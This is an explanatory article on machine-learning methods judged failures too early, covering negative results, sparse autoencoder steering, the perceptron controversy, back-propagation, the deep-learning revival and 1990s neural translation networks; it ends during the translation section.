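# Methods judged failures too early and later revived with more effort or scale

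## What it means to judge a method a failure

In machine learning, programs acquire a skill from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Theory seldom predicts which methods will work, so researchers find out by experiment, and much of what they try fails at first. Occasionally the field drops a method after such a failure and discovers years later that it works well. Multilayer neural networks are the best-known case, and neural translation had a similar history. In AI safety, the question of whether an early failure is conclusive has come up about debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge. Many other methods failed early and have kept failing, and telling the two groups apart requires knowing how much a failed experiment can establish.

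A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a fixed function to the sum. The weights are the network's parameters, and large modern networks have billions of them. To train the network, a program repeatedly runs examples through it, measures the error and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Scale means the size of the network, the amount of training data and the computation used in training.

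A language model is a neural network that, given some text, assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. It generates new text by picking one, adding it to the text, and repeating. In reinforcement learning, a system produces outputs, a person or a scoring rule gives them scores called rewards, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of output more likely.

Researchers compare a new method with a baseline, a simpler or better-established procedure for the same job. A negative result is an experiment in which the method did not do what its designers hoped, or did no better than the baseline. It is a null result if the experiment found no reliable difference between the two. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) write in *Position* that the field's usual null hypothesis is that a proposed method does not predict significantly better than existing methods on a relevant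 set of problems. This comparison is demanding because a method can do its job well and still produce a negative result if a simpler method does it better.

### Three claims from one experiment

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model answers better when it criticises its first attempt. She takes one small model and writes one prompt, an instruction to look for faults in its answer and then write a new one. She tests this on fifty questions. The model gets 31 right without the critique and 30 with it.

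She could now claim that this implementation failed on this task, in the sense that this model with this prompt does not gain from critique on questions of this sort. Even that goes a little beyond the evidence, because with fifty questions in each run, and treating the two runs as independent samples, the data are compatible with anything from about 21 percentage points of harm to 17 points of help.

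A bolder claim is that the method fails in general, meaning that asking models to criticise and revise their answers does not improve them. To support that claim, she would have to know what happens with a larger model, a better prompt, or questions on which the model makes mistakes it could notice, and she tried none of these.

Her boldest conclusion would be that the idea behind the method is wrong. That idea is presumably that finding a mistake is easier than avoiding one. Other methods rest on the same idea, such as having a second model or a person write the critique, and her fifty questions are weak evidence about whether those would work. For evidence against the idea itself, she would need a different experiment, such as planting known errors and finding that capable models miss them even when told to look.

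People easily slide from the narrow claim to the wide ones. Steinhardt (2018), in *Research as a stochastic decision process*, lists confusing a high-level approach with one low-level version of it among the intuitions that mislead researchers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes a more general form of the problem, which it calls holist underdetermination. Nobody can test a hypothesis in isolation, so a failed prediction leaves open which of several assumptions to give up. The researcher's result casts doubt on all her assumptions together, including that her code ran the prompt correctly, that her grading recognised right answers, and that the model was strong enough to write a useful critique.

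Karl and colleagues list common reasons a machine learning method may appear to fail: untuned settings, the wrong type of test problem and faulty code. They add that this list doesn't justify dismissing negative results, because a small positive result may equally come from lucky settings or hand-picked data. They are right that both kinds of result need careful experiments. But one genuine success is enough to refute the claim that a method fails in general, while one failure refutes only the claim that it works in that set-up. Concluding that a method fails in general therefore takes many failures, preferably in conditions that favoured it.

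### A real example: steering with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to represent a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a concept people would recognise. If so, they could steer the model, for example by turning up the "baseball" feature to make it write about baseball.

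In 2025 Wu and colleagues introduced AxBench, a benchmark that scores steered text from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for containing the concept, then combines the three scores. Sparse autoencoders did badly. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) reproduces the scores for one model at two layers. The autoencoders scored 0.191 and 0.140, LoRA (a low-compute form of further training) scored about 0.6 at both layers, and telling the model what to write about scored about 1.07.

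Arad and colleagues thought the autoencoders had scored poorly partly because of how features were chosen. Researchers usually picked a feature by the input text that activates it, but a feature that responds to a word does not necessarily make the model produce that word. For example, when they amplified a feature that responds to "primary", the model ended up repeating the word "school". So they scored each feature by its effect on the model's output and removed those with low scores. With the strictest filter they reported, the autoencoders scored 0.546 and 0.470, two to three times the previously published figures or better.

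The filter explains only part of the improvement, since their own runs without it already gave 0.293 and 0.387. An average over the features that pass a filter also leaves out the concepts for which the autoencoder had no good feature. Even so, the original experiment was more a test of one way of choosing features than of the method, and the claim that the method fails in general lost much of its support on the narrow question of steering.

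### Premature negative verdicts

A negative verdict on a method is premature if three conditions hold:

1. Someone tried the method.
2. Someone concluded from the trial that the method does not work, or acted on that conclusion.
3. The method later worked, by the standard of the original test.

Neglecting a method is different from trying it and judging it a failure. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) recounts that Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose computing machine in 1837 but never built it, partly because he had difficulty making parts with the correct precision. His idea was good and came early, but it was not judged a failure in this sense, because nobody ran the machine and saw it fail.

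Judging a method a failure requires drawing a conclusion about it. If the researcher with the fifty questions reports her numbers, says that they settle little and moves on for unrelated reasons, a later success with critique doesn't contradict her. A careful researcher can still reach a premature verdict, because a conclusion that was reasonable given the computers and data of its day can turn out to go further than the evidence supported.

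The condition about later success causes the most argument, because people keep using a method's name after the method has changed. Suppose "the critique method", a prompt asking a model to check its own answers, is judged a failure. Ten years later, another group trains a separate model on a hundred thousand critiques by human experts, has it correct the first model's answers, and uses the same name. If the new procedure works, that does not show that the old one would have worked with more effort. If a shared name were enough, hardly any negative verdict could be correct, since somebody can always give the old name to something that works.

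Every revival changes something, so it matters which changes make a new method. A larger network, more data or better-chosen settings leave the method the same, and whoever first described it would recognise the later version. A new source of information or a new division of labour usually makes a new method. The wording of the original verdict also matters, because a later success overturns the verdict only if the verdict ruled that success out. The success of a trained critic refutes a verdict on the whole idea, such as "Models cannot profit from critique", but the narrower verdict that "Prompting a model to criticise itself does not help" still stands.

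Sparse autoencoders do not so far meet the third condition. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, went further than Arad and colleagues by labelling features with the tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For several of the sites, the features steered about as well as the LoRA reference, although only for features that their procedure had selected. They write that steering is still not fully competitive with prompting, the simplest baseline, so the original complaint that simple baselines do better still holds for prompting.

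Success at a different task would not undo this failure. *Position* (2025), a paper defending sparse autoencoders, argues that the negative results concern acting on concepts that researchers already know, while the promising ones concern discovering concepts they had not thought of. That may well be a reason to keep working on the method, but it judges the method by a different standard. Researchers also dispute whether the method's measured successes mean much. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of the autoencoders at random values and got nearly the same scores as with fully trained ones, for example 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the model's behaviour.

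### Exploration depth

How much a negative result should count depends on how thoroughly someone tried the method, its exploration depth. This has four dimensions.

**System size** is the scale at which researchers ran the method. Some methods do nothing below a certain size, so a failure below it is weak evidence about how they perform above it. Researchers also can't choose the size freely, because some methods run badly on the available machines. Hooker's example is the capsule network, a design for recognising images. Its operations run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the specialised chips that train most large networks, so it is difficult to test fairly at scale. She calls the general phenomenon the hardware lottery.

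**Search over settings** is the effort that went into choosing the settings a method leaves open, such as the size of each training step or the wording of a prompt. In steering, one such setting is the strength, meaning how far to turn a feature up. According to Jørgensen and Hansen, the original AxBench experiment chose one strength for all features, while they tried twenty strengths and chose separately for each feature and label. Popular methods tend to get more of this attention. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) observes that once a class of models catches on, more people tune it and find better configurations, which improves its results further. A new, less popular method may therefore lose to a baseline that has been tuned for years.

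**Design variants** are different ways of building the same method, such as choosing features by their effect on output. Trying variants can also strengthen a negative result. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised in ways not seen in training. The autoencoders did worse than the nearly perfect baseline, a linear probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity directly. The team thought they might have trained the autoencoders on the wrong kind of text, so they retrained some from scratch on conversations and adapted others in several ways. The variants performed about equally well, and adapting to conversations closed only about half the gap with the probe.

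**Strength of the test** is an experiment's ability to show a benefit if there is one. It depends on the number of trials, the choice of tasks and the quality of the baseline. Small experiments very easily find "no difference". *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) notes that if a second null result counts as a successful replication of the first, researchers can virtually always succeed by making the samples small enough. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) adds that the conventional significance test can provide evidence only against the hypothesis of no effect, never for it.

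*Bayesian probabilistic statements for communicating clinical trial results* re-analysed 130 negative medical trials, which included 113 outcomes expressed as ratios, none of them statistically significant. For 23 of those outcomes, the probability that the treatment was better than the control exceeded 90 per cent, and this was still true of 20 under a heavily sceptical starting assumption. A fair share of the "failures" were probably treatments with small benefits that the trials lacked the statistical power to confirm.

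Studying a method in greater depth does not always rescue it. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that a more rigorous follow-up to some early tests of sparse autoencoders as classifiers gave "substantially more negative" results than the early tests had.

### Verdicts in print and verdicts by departure

Some negative verdicts are published with a named author, specific wording and an experiment, so anyone can later check them against the evidence. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as classifiers under four kinds of difficulty: scarce data, imbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. They found no consistent advantage over the baselines, but added that they "cannot discount SAEs' utility on other tasks". Smith and colleagues announced that they were giving fundamental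 research on SAEs a lower priority, while denying that the method was useless. They said that no single negative result had influenced them much, and that they were swayed by the shortage of convincing positive results across several projects. They also conceded that "it's extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues".

Sometimes the only sign that researchers judged a method a failure is that they stopped working on it. According to *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2020), researchers explored neural networks for translation in the 1990s, lacked enough translated text and computing power, and abandoned the idea. It came back only after a neural language model succeeded in speech recognition in 2007. Karl and colleagues explain that a method that does not beat the best existing one is unlikely to get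 published, so researchers may quickly drop it. Nobody then records which sizes, settings and variants they tried.

Leaving a subject is also ambiguous evidence of what a researcher believed about the method. People leave because a grant ends or a neighbouring field looks livelier, and some may have thought all along that the method would work on better machines. It is safest to read a departure as a judgment of failure only when someone involved, then or later, cites disappointing results as the reason. Even then, it is often impossible to tell whether the people who left had given up on the implementation, the method or the idea.

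## Perceptrons and multilayer neural networks, 1958 to 2012

Two of the three main American groups working on neural networks moved to other subjects in the mid-1960s, without publishing any formal judgment against the networks. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a book of theorems about what the simplest networks cannot compute. Later writers often blame the book for the whole retreat and attribute to it a theorem about multilayer networks that it does not contain.

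### Rosenblatt's perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, described the perceptron in 1958, and his group built a machine called the Mark 1 at about the same time. Olazaran (1991) describes its layout in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, a doctoral thesis for which he interviewed many of the people involved. A grid of 400 light sensors sent signals along fixed, random wiring to 512 "association units". Each association unit fired if the sum of its inputs reached a threshold. The association units fed eight response units, which gave the machine's answer. Only the weights on the connections into the response units were adjustable. Each was a variable resistor with its own motor, and the 512 weights and their wiring filled a room.

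A response unit fires if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches the threshold θ. With n inputs v and weights w, the condition is

w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ ≥ θ

Rosenblatt's learning rule, published in 1960, works as follows.

1. Set the weights to small random values.
2. Present a pattern whose correct answer t is known (1 for "fire", 0 for "stay silent"), and note the unit's output o.
3. If o equals t, change nothing.
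4. If the unit stayed silent and should have fired, add a small amount η to the weight of every input that was active. If it fired and should have stayed silent, subtract η from those weights.
5. Move to the next pattern, and keep cycling through the patterns until the unit makes no mistakes.

Each weight changes by η(t − o)v, and the threshold moves in the opposite direction. Suppose two active inputs have weights 0.2 and −0.4, the threshold is 0.5, η is 0.5, and the unit should fire. The sum is −0.2, which is below the threshold, so the unit does not fire. The rule raises the weights to 0.7 and 0.1 and lowers the threshold to 0. The sum is now 0.8, so the unit fires.

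Rosenblatt also had a theorem that if any setting of the weights gives the right answer for every pattern, this procedure finds one after a finite number of corrections. Minsky, who became his best-known critic, told an interviewer that he had not believed the claim at first and greatly admired Rosenblatt for guessing it. But the theorem does not establish whether a suitable setting exists or how long the search will take.

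Bernard Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff at Stanford University published a slightly different rule the same year. They computed the error from the weighted sum before applying the threshold, so larger errors produced larger corrections. The method that eventually trained multilayer networks grew out of this rule.

### Why one unit cannot compute exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is the function of two inputs that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose a single unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ computed it. Each of the four possible inputs then imposes a condition:

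- Input (0, 0) must give 0, so 0 < θ.
- Input (0, 1) must give 1, so w₂ ≥ θ.
- Input (1, 0) must give 1, so w₁ ≥ θ.
- Input (1, 1) must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ < θ.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, w₁ + w₂ must be greater than θ, which contradicts the last condition. No such unit exists, so no learning rule can find weights for one.

Adding one unit between input and output removes the problem. This "hidden" unit receives both inputs with weight 1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so it fires only for (1, 1). The output unit receives both inputs with weight 1 and the hidden unit's output with weight −2, and has a threshold of 0.5. For (1, 1) its total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it does not fire, while a single active input gives a total of 1, so it fires.

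All of this was known before 1969. Olazaran found it in a 1961 review by J. K. Hawkins, who used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of one adjustable layer and added that a network with more layers could compute any logical function. Hawkins also identified the real difficulty, the lack of a general rule for training the intermediate layers.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

*Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) analyses a perceptron slightly richer than a single unit fed with raw inputs. This perceptron first computes many simple yes-or-no functions of a picture, called partial predicates, and then takes a weighted vote among them. Rosenblatt's association units are partial predicates in this sense. If a partial predicate may depend on every point of the picture, the perceptron can compute any yes-or-no function of the picture, because that one predicate can compute the function itself.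 For example, a perceptron can easily compute exclusive-or if one association unit receives both inputs. The interesting theorems therefore concern perceptrons with restricted predicates, either "diameter-limited" (each predicate depends only on points within a small area) or "order-limited" (each depends on at most some fixed number of points).

Minsky and Papert's main example in *Perceptrons* is connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece. Three long horizontal lines, one above another, illustrate the argument. At each end, a short vertical stroke joins the middle line to either the top or the bottom line. The figure is connected if the two strokes go to different lines, but if both go to the same line, the remaining line is separate.

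If the lines in the drawing are long enough, no predicate in a diameter-limited perceptron covers points near both ends. The perceptron's total is then the sum of a part that depends on the left end, a part that depends on the right end, and a part that depends on neither. With both strokes at the top, the figure is disconnected, so the total S must not exceed the threshold. Moving only the left stroke down connects the figure, so the left part must rise by some amount a that takes S + a over the threshold. Moving only the right stroke down also connects it, so the right part must rise by some amount b that takes S + b over the threshold. Both a and b are therefore positive. Moving both strokes down gives S + a + b, which is also over the threshold, so the perceptron classifies a disconnected figure as connected. This is the same contradiction as for exclusive-or, with the two ends of the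 drawing in place of the two inputs.

Minsky and Papert extended the result to order-limited perceptrons, whose predicates each depend on a limited number of points. On a grid of 100 by 100 points with its edges joined, any perceptron that computes connectedness needs predicates that each depend on many hundreds of points. They also showed that parity, which is whether the number of active points is odd or even, requires a predicate that covers all of them. Exclusive-or is parity for two points. Finally, they showed that, for some functions a perceptron could compute in principle, the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest, or the time the learning rule takes, grows faster than exponentially with the number of points.

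Other results were favourable. A perceptron can tell whether a figure is convex using predicates that each look at only three points, since a figure is not convex exactly when some point outside it lies on the line segment between two points inside it. In *One AI or Many?*, a reply to the revival of neural networks, Papert (1988) says that more than half of the book was about surprising things that perceptrons can do.

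Minsky and Papert also wrote in the book that perhaps a hundred groups had worked on such machines, with generally disappointing results. They said that performance fell off quickly as the tasks got harder, and that making the machines larger and running them longer usually did not help much. This seems to have been a fair report on the machines of the 1960s, but those machines had one adjustable layer or no good way of training a second, so the results gave little evidence of how a trainable multilayer network would perform at larger sizes.

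### What they conjectured

In a passage of *Perceptrons* reproduced by the quotation site Quotewise, Minsky and Papert considered extending the perceptron to a many-layered machine whose only restriction was that it had no loops. They saw no reason why the perceptron's attractive features, such as its learning theorem, should carry over. They gave their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", but urged researchers to find out whether it was right. They allowed that someone might discover a powerful convergence theorem, or a deep reason why none could be found.

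The theorems in *Perceptrons* covered machines with one adjustable layer and restricted predicates. The word "sterile" was Minsky and Papert's guess about everything beyond those machines, and they labelled it as a guess, but readers confused the two. Papert writes that people took the book as proof that neural networks had no future as models of the mind, and he attributes this to a culture in AI that wanted overall judgments of mechanisms.

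Short accounts of *Perceptrons* can still mislead. Lehigh University's exhibition text, *Perceptrons; an Introduction to Computational Geometry*, lists the perceptron's trouble with exclusive-or among the book's main points and attributes the book's huge influence to it, but does not mention that a hidden unit solves the problem. An essay in Triple Ampersand (2020) contrasts this "official history" with what researchers in the field knew, yet repeats the claim that the book led to a decade and a half without AI research, when research on other AI methods did well in those years.

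In an interview recorded long after the 1969 book, Minsky called it a "false rumor" that a different way of training had overcome the limitations, and said that the original problem remained for networks with many layers but no loops. The book had left that question open.

### The attempts to train more than one layer

The learning rules of 1960 work because the trainer knows what each output unit should have done. Hidden units have no correct output of their own, so when the network errs, the trainer must work out which of them contributed to the error and in which direction to adjust them. According to Olazaran, all three main groups worked on this problem.

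Widrow's group at Stanford built "madalines", in which several units ("adalines") receive the same input and a fixed device takes a majority vote. If the vote should be +1 but three of five units output −1, the training rule corrects only the one of those three whose weighted sum is closest to the desired answer. William Ridgway, a doctoral student, found that this usually reached a solution if the machine was capable of one. The rule depends on the vote being fixed, which makes it clear which way a hidden unit should change. The group went on to study madalines with two adjustable layers but found no comparably powerful rule for them. Meanwhile, its members successfully applied their methods to adaptive filters and antennas, and gradually moved into that work. "Adaline" originally stood for "adaptive linear neuron", but the group changed it to "adaptive linear element" after neural networks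 went out of favour.

Charles Rosen's group at Stanford Research Institute built the largest machine of the period. Rosenblatt had visited around 1959, looking for engineers who could make a better adjustable weight than a motorised resistor. Rosen and A. E. Brain used magnetic cores, and their machine, Minos, had 6,600 adjustable weights. A hundred lenses projected copies of an image through a hundred photographic masks, which picked out simple features. The results went to 66 threshold units, whose outputs were combined by a fixed majority vote. In one test the machine had to sort 75 slides of military map symbols into 15 categories. After 75 passes through the slides it still made about five errors per pass, and the experiment ended when the projector broke. The machine had been trained on these same slides, so it would have done worse on new ones. The army's contracts ran until January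 1966, and the group then took up a robotics project that used the rival, symbolic approach.

Rosenblatt also studied perceptrons with a second layer of association units, which he said generalised considerably better. His 1962 book *Principles of Neurodynamics* described a procedure for passing corrections back from the response units towards the sensors, but he had no efficient version of it. Olazaran quotes the book's list of fifteen open problems, which includes finding an efficient way to train the earlier connections. Rosenblatt called the first twelve problems, including that one, "mopping-up" operations. He was much more pessimistic about telling a figure from its background, which is close to the connectedness problem, and about recognising relations such as "inside". He was still working on perceptrons when he died in a sailing accident in 1971, on his 43rd birthday.

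### Why the work stopped

Olazaran treats the episode as a controversy that closed in the late 1960s and reopened twenty years later. He gives a large role to the rise of symbolic AI, which tries to build intelligence from programs that manipulate symbols according to rules. Its centres were MIT, Carnegie and Stanford, where a defence agency then called ARPA paid for computers that network researchers mostly lacked. Until June 1964, Rosen's group had no digital computer and had to build every experiment as a physical machine. Olazaran finds that the crisis was well advanced by the mid-1960s, so the publication of Perceptrons in 1969 was only a final push. He adds that Minsky's arguments had circulated since the late 1950s, and the researchers he interviewed confirmed that these had done damage before the book appeared.

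His theory of science is harder to accept. He holds that the closing of a controversy decides which side is technically superior, so technical superiority cannot explain why the controversy closed. Yet his own chapters contain a good technical explanation. All three groups needed a way to train hidden units, none found one, and Widrow's group left for problems on which its existing rule worked. The lack of a training method would have discouraged people even with generous funding. Money and fashion better explain why so few newcomers took up the problem over the next fifteen years.

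Papert admits "some hostility" behind the research, and says that part of the motive was annoyance that money and effort were going into misguided practical uses of networks. He denies that the computers of the day had held networks back, arguing that the influential demonstrations of the 1980s ran on small machines and "could have been done in 1970 with ease". If he is right, hardware alone does not explain why networks stalled. But his argument also weakens his own position, because it means the 1969 judgment came before experiments that would have challenged it and that needed little computing power.

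Some rough arithmetic suggests he was right that small networks could have been trained on the computers of the time. His example network learned exclusive-or after 558 rounds of the four cases. That takes a few hundred thousand arithmetic operations, or less than a second on the fastest computers of the late 1960s, which managed at least a million a second. LeCun, Boser and colleagues described a more demanding network in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989). It had 9,760 independent weights, not many more than Minos, and misread about 5 per cent of new digits after 23 passes through 7,291 digits from American envelopes. At a million operations a second, that training would take roughly eighteen hours. A laboratory with good access to one of the fastest computers could have done it in 1970, but the network researchers of the 1960s did not have such access.

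A network of 12 million weights, the size that set a record on handwritten digits in 2010, would have needed about seven weeks on such a computer for a single pass through 60,000 images, and more memory than the machine had. The hardware was therefore good enough for discovering how to train hidden layers and showing that it worked on a modest problem, but not for producing the results that eventually convinced the sceptics.

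### Back-propagation

*Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) made the missing rule widely known. Others had worked out the mathematics earlier, notably Paul Werbos in a 1974 thesis, but their work had not drawn a following.

The obstacle had been the threshold. If a unit jumps from 0 to 1, a tiny change in a weight usually alters nothing, so there is no way to see whether the change was in a helpful direction. Rumelhart and colleagues replaced the jump with a smooth S-shaped curve, o = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the unit's weighted sum. Its slope at any point is o(1 − o). Every weight in the network now has a small, calculable effect on the final error, and training goes like this:

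1. Run a pattern forward through the network and record each unit's output.
2. For each output unit, compute an error signal δ = (t − o) × o(1 − o), the size of the miss times the slope of the curve.
3. For each unit in the layer below, add up the error signals of the units it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight, and multiply the total by that unit's own slope. This is its δ.
4. Repeat step 3, layer by layer, back to the input.
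5. Change each weight by η × δ × v, where δ belongs to the unit that receives the connection and v is the signal travelling along it.

Step 5 is Widrow and Hoff's correction with a slope factor added. Step 3 is new, and it assigns each hidden unit its share of the error. The backward sweep takes about as much computation as running the network forward, so one pass yields a correction for every weight.

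Minsky and Papert had imagined that either a powerful convergence theorem or a profound reason for failure would settle the matter, but neither appeared. Back-propagation isn't guaranteed to find the best weights and can get stuck on poor ones, but in practice it often finds good ones. Its success overturned the judgment that the many-layered machine was sterile. By the standard of the previous section, though, a new rule for assigning blame for errors is more than the old method with more effort, so the failures of the 1960s remain failures of the rules then in use.

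The revival of neural networks did not persuade Papert, who warned in 1988 that its results came from toy problems and that networks "scale very badly". Nobody had much evidence either way, but results over the next decade at first suggested he might be right.

### The second retreat

Neural networks did useful work in the 1990s. One with a single hidden layer played backgammon, and somewhat deeper ones designed for images read cheques. But ordinary networks with many hidden layers were hard to train. As the error signal travels back through the network, each layer multiplies it by the slope of the S-shaped curve, which is never more than a quarter. Unless the weights are large, five layers shrink the signal by a factor of about a thousand or more, so the layers nearest the input hardly learn. *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent Is Difficult* (Bengio, Simard and Frasconi,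 1994) analysed a version of this problem in networks that process sequences.

In the same years neural networks gained an attractive rival, the support vector machine. It maps the data into a space with many more dimensions and finds the boundary there that leaves the widest margin between two classes. Its training problem has a single best solution, which a standard procedure always finds, and it has fewer settings to choose. Neural networks could match its accuracy. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) compared many methods on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. The neural network LeNet-5, with about 60,000 weights, misread 0.8 per cent of the test digits when its training set included distorted copies, and the best support vector machine had the same error rate. But the support vector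 machine was easier to use and had more theory behind it.

*Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, 2003) reports that in 2000 the organisers of the field's main conference, which had "neural" in its own name, pointed out that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted. A failed experiment does not explain this second retreat well, since the method was performing about as well as its competitor on the standard test. People had judged its prospects from difficulties with deep networks that they had studied only on small machines.

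Interest returned after 2006, when Hinton, Osindero and Teh published *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*. They trained a deep network one layer at a time without labels, then used labels to adjust it. The network misclassified 1.25 per cent of the MNIST digits, against 1.51 per cent for the best ordinary back-propagation network in their comparison. Many researchers concluded that deep networks needed some such preparation because plain back-propagation could not train them from a random start.

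### How much came from computation alone

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep, Big, Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, tested that belief directly. They trained plain layers of units by plain back-propagation from random starting weights, without the preparation that Hinton's group had used. They used graphics processors, chips made for video games that perform many simple operations at once, which by their measurement trained the networks about forty times as fast as an ordinary processor. They also slightly rotated, stretched and warped the training images afresh on every pass, so that the network always had new examples. Their largest network, with five hidden layers, misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, the best result published until then. Training it took 114.5 hours and would have taken more than six months without the graphics processor.

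Simard and colleagues had trained a plain network with one hidden layer on the same digits seven years earlier, so comparing the two papers gives a rough division of credit.

| Plain network | Weights | Distorted training images | Test errors out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simard and colleagues, 1 hidden layer | about 0.64 million | no | 160 |
| Simard and colleagues, 1 hidden layer | about 0.64 million | yes | 70 |
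| Cireşan and colleagues, 2 hidden layers | 1.34 million | yes | 49 |
| Cireşan and colleagues, 5 hidden layers | 12.11 million | yes | 35 |

Distorting the training images cut the errors by more than half with the network unchanged. Larger and deeper networks halved the errors again, but the two groups used somewhat different distortions, so size may not explain all of the second reduction. The difference between Cireşan's smallest and largest networks was also only 14 errors, not much more than chance could produce. The network and the training rule were essentially those of 1986. On this one problem, faster computation and extra data made by distorting images were enough for a method that many had written off to set the record.

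Handwritten digits are an easy problem, however, and by 2010 every good method made few errors on them. A result on ImageNet, a collection of photographs from the web, changed opinion. Entrants in its 2012 competition trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories and had five guesses at the category of each new one. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered a network with 60 million weights, a thousand times as many as LeNet-5 (*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2012). Their best entry, an average of several networks, had an error rate of 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up, which used other methods. Even without averaging, one of their networks had an error rate of 18.2 per cent, well below the runner-up's.

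Computation was a large part of this. They trained each network for five to six days on two graphics processors, and wrote that memory and patience were the main limits on its size. But they had changed more than Cireşan's group had:

- The early layers were convolutional, meaning that each unit responds to a small patch of the image and the same weights serve every patch. LeCun's networks had worked this way since 1989.
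- In place of the S-shaped curve they used a unit whose output is zero for a negative sum and equal to the sum otherwise. Its slope is 1 wherever the unit is active, which lessens the shrinking of the error signal. In a test on a smaller data set, a network of such units reached the same training error six times as fast.
- During training they switched off half the units in two of the layers at random for each example, a technique called dropout. Without it the network fitted the training images too closely and did substantially worse on others.

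Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained their 2012 network on ImageNet, a labelled collection of photographs that did not exist before 2009. Nobody at the time ran a 1986-style network of the same size on the same photographs, so it isn't possible to say how much of their eleven-point lead in that year's ImageNet competition came from computing power. That power was necessary, since no one could have trained 60 million weights on a 1990s processor in a reasonable time, but it probably would not have been enough without the changes in design.

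### What is still true of the 1969 verdict

The theorems remain true and still apply inside modern networks. The last layer of an image classifier is normally a set of weighted sums, much like Rosenblatt's response units, and can separate only categories that earlier layers have made separable.

Minsky and Papert also maintained that a system cannot learn much quickly unless it starts with substantial structure. The 2012 network had such structure, because convolution builds in the assumption that an edge is an edge wherever it appears. Cireşan's plain network did not, but it learned from distorted images that a slightly tilted 3 is still a 3. Much more data can make up for less built-in structure. In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues found that a design with less built-in knowledge of images did worse than convolutional networks when trained on about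 a million photographs, and did better only when trained on somewhere between 14 million and 300 million.

Of the problems raised against perceptrons, parity has remained the hardest. A multilayer network can represent it with no more hidden units than inputs, which is why hidden units solve exclusive-or, the two-input case. Learning parity from examples is much harder. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah trained networks to learn the parity of an unknown subset of the inputs. With about thirty inputs, the networks did no better than guessing. The corrections made during training are almost identical whichever subset is the right one, so they give almost no information about how to adjust the weights. More layers do not help, and a faster computer helps only if it is fast enough to try the subsets one after another.

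## Neural networks for translation and for games

In the 1990s some researchers applied back-propagation to translation and to board games. Their networks did well on small problems, but most of the field preferred other methods. In 2013 and 2014 closely related networks succeeded on much harder problems. These revivals required fewer new inventions than the perceptron's, so it is easier to examine how much of the later success came from size.

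### Translation networks in 1997

Two groups in Spain published translation networks in 1997. Both used recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and combine each new item with their state, a list of numbers that serves as a memory of the sequence so far.

In *Recursive hetero-associative memories for translation*, Forcada and Ñeco (1997) built a single state from the whole input string and then produced the output string from it. Researchers now call this arrangement an encoder-decoder. They described the tasks it learned as simple.

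Castaño and Casacuberta (1997), in *A connectionist approach to machine translation*, used a single recurrent network to read the source sentence and produce the translation. It received the source words in order, each with a few of its neighbours, and translated word by word as it read. Castaño, Casacuberta and Vidal (1997), in *Machine Translation using Neural Networks and Finite-State Models*, compared this network with finite-state transducers, which translate by following learned transitions between a finite set of states. The sentences described drawings of circles, squares and triangles, and a harder version of the task also included sentences about adding and removing shapes. Each language had a vocabulary of about 30 words. They tested on 6,000 new sentences and counted a translation as correct only if every word matched.

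| Spanish to English | Training pairs | Network, sentences correct | Best transducer, sentences correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a drawing | 500 | 86.7% | 18.9% |
| Describing a drawing | 1,500 | 97.9% | 58.7% |
| Also adding and removing shapes | 500 | 53.1% | 1.1% |
| Also adding and removing shapes | 3,000 | 98.4% | 48.7% |

These results were good, but the networks took days or even weeks to train, while the transducers took minutes. The largest network had 80,360 weights. It had 140 hidden units and a separate input unit for every word of the vocabulary at each of 14 positions, so its size grew in proportion to the vocabulary. With 30,000 words in each language, the same design would have had about 63 million weights.

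Translation also posed a fundamental problem, because languages order their words differently and a pair of sentences doesn't show which source word produced which target word. In another paper, Ñeco and Forcada pointed out that a network has to learn this alignment itself, and they proposed a new error function to help it.

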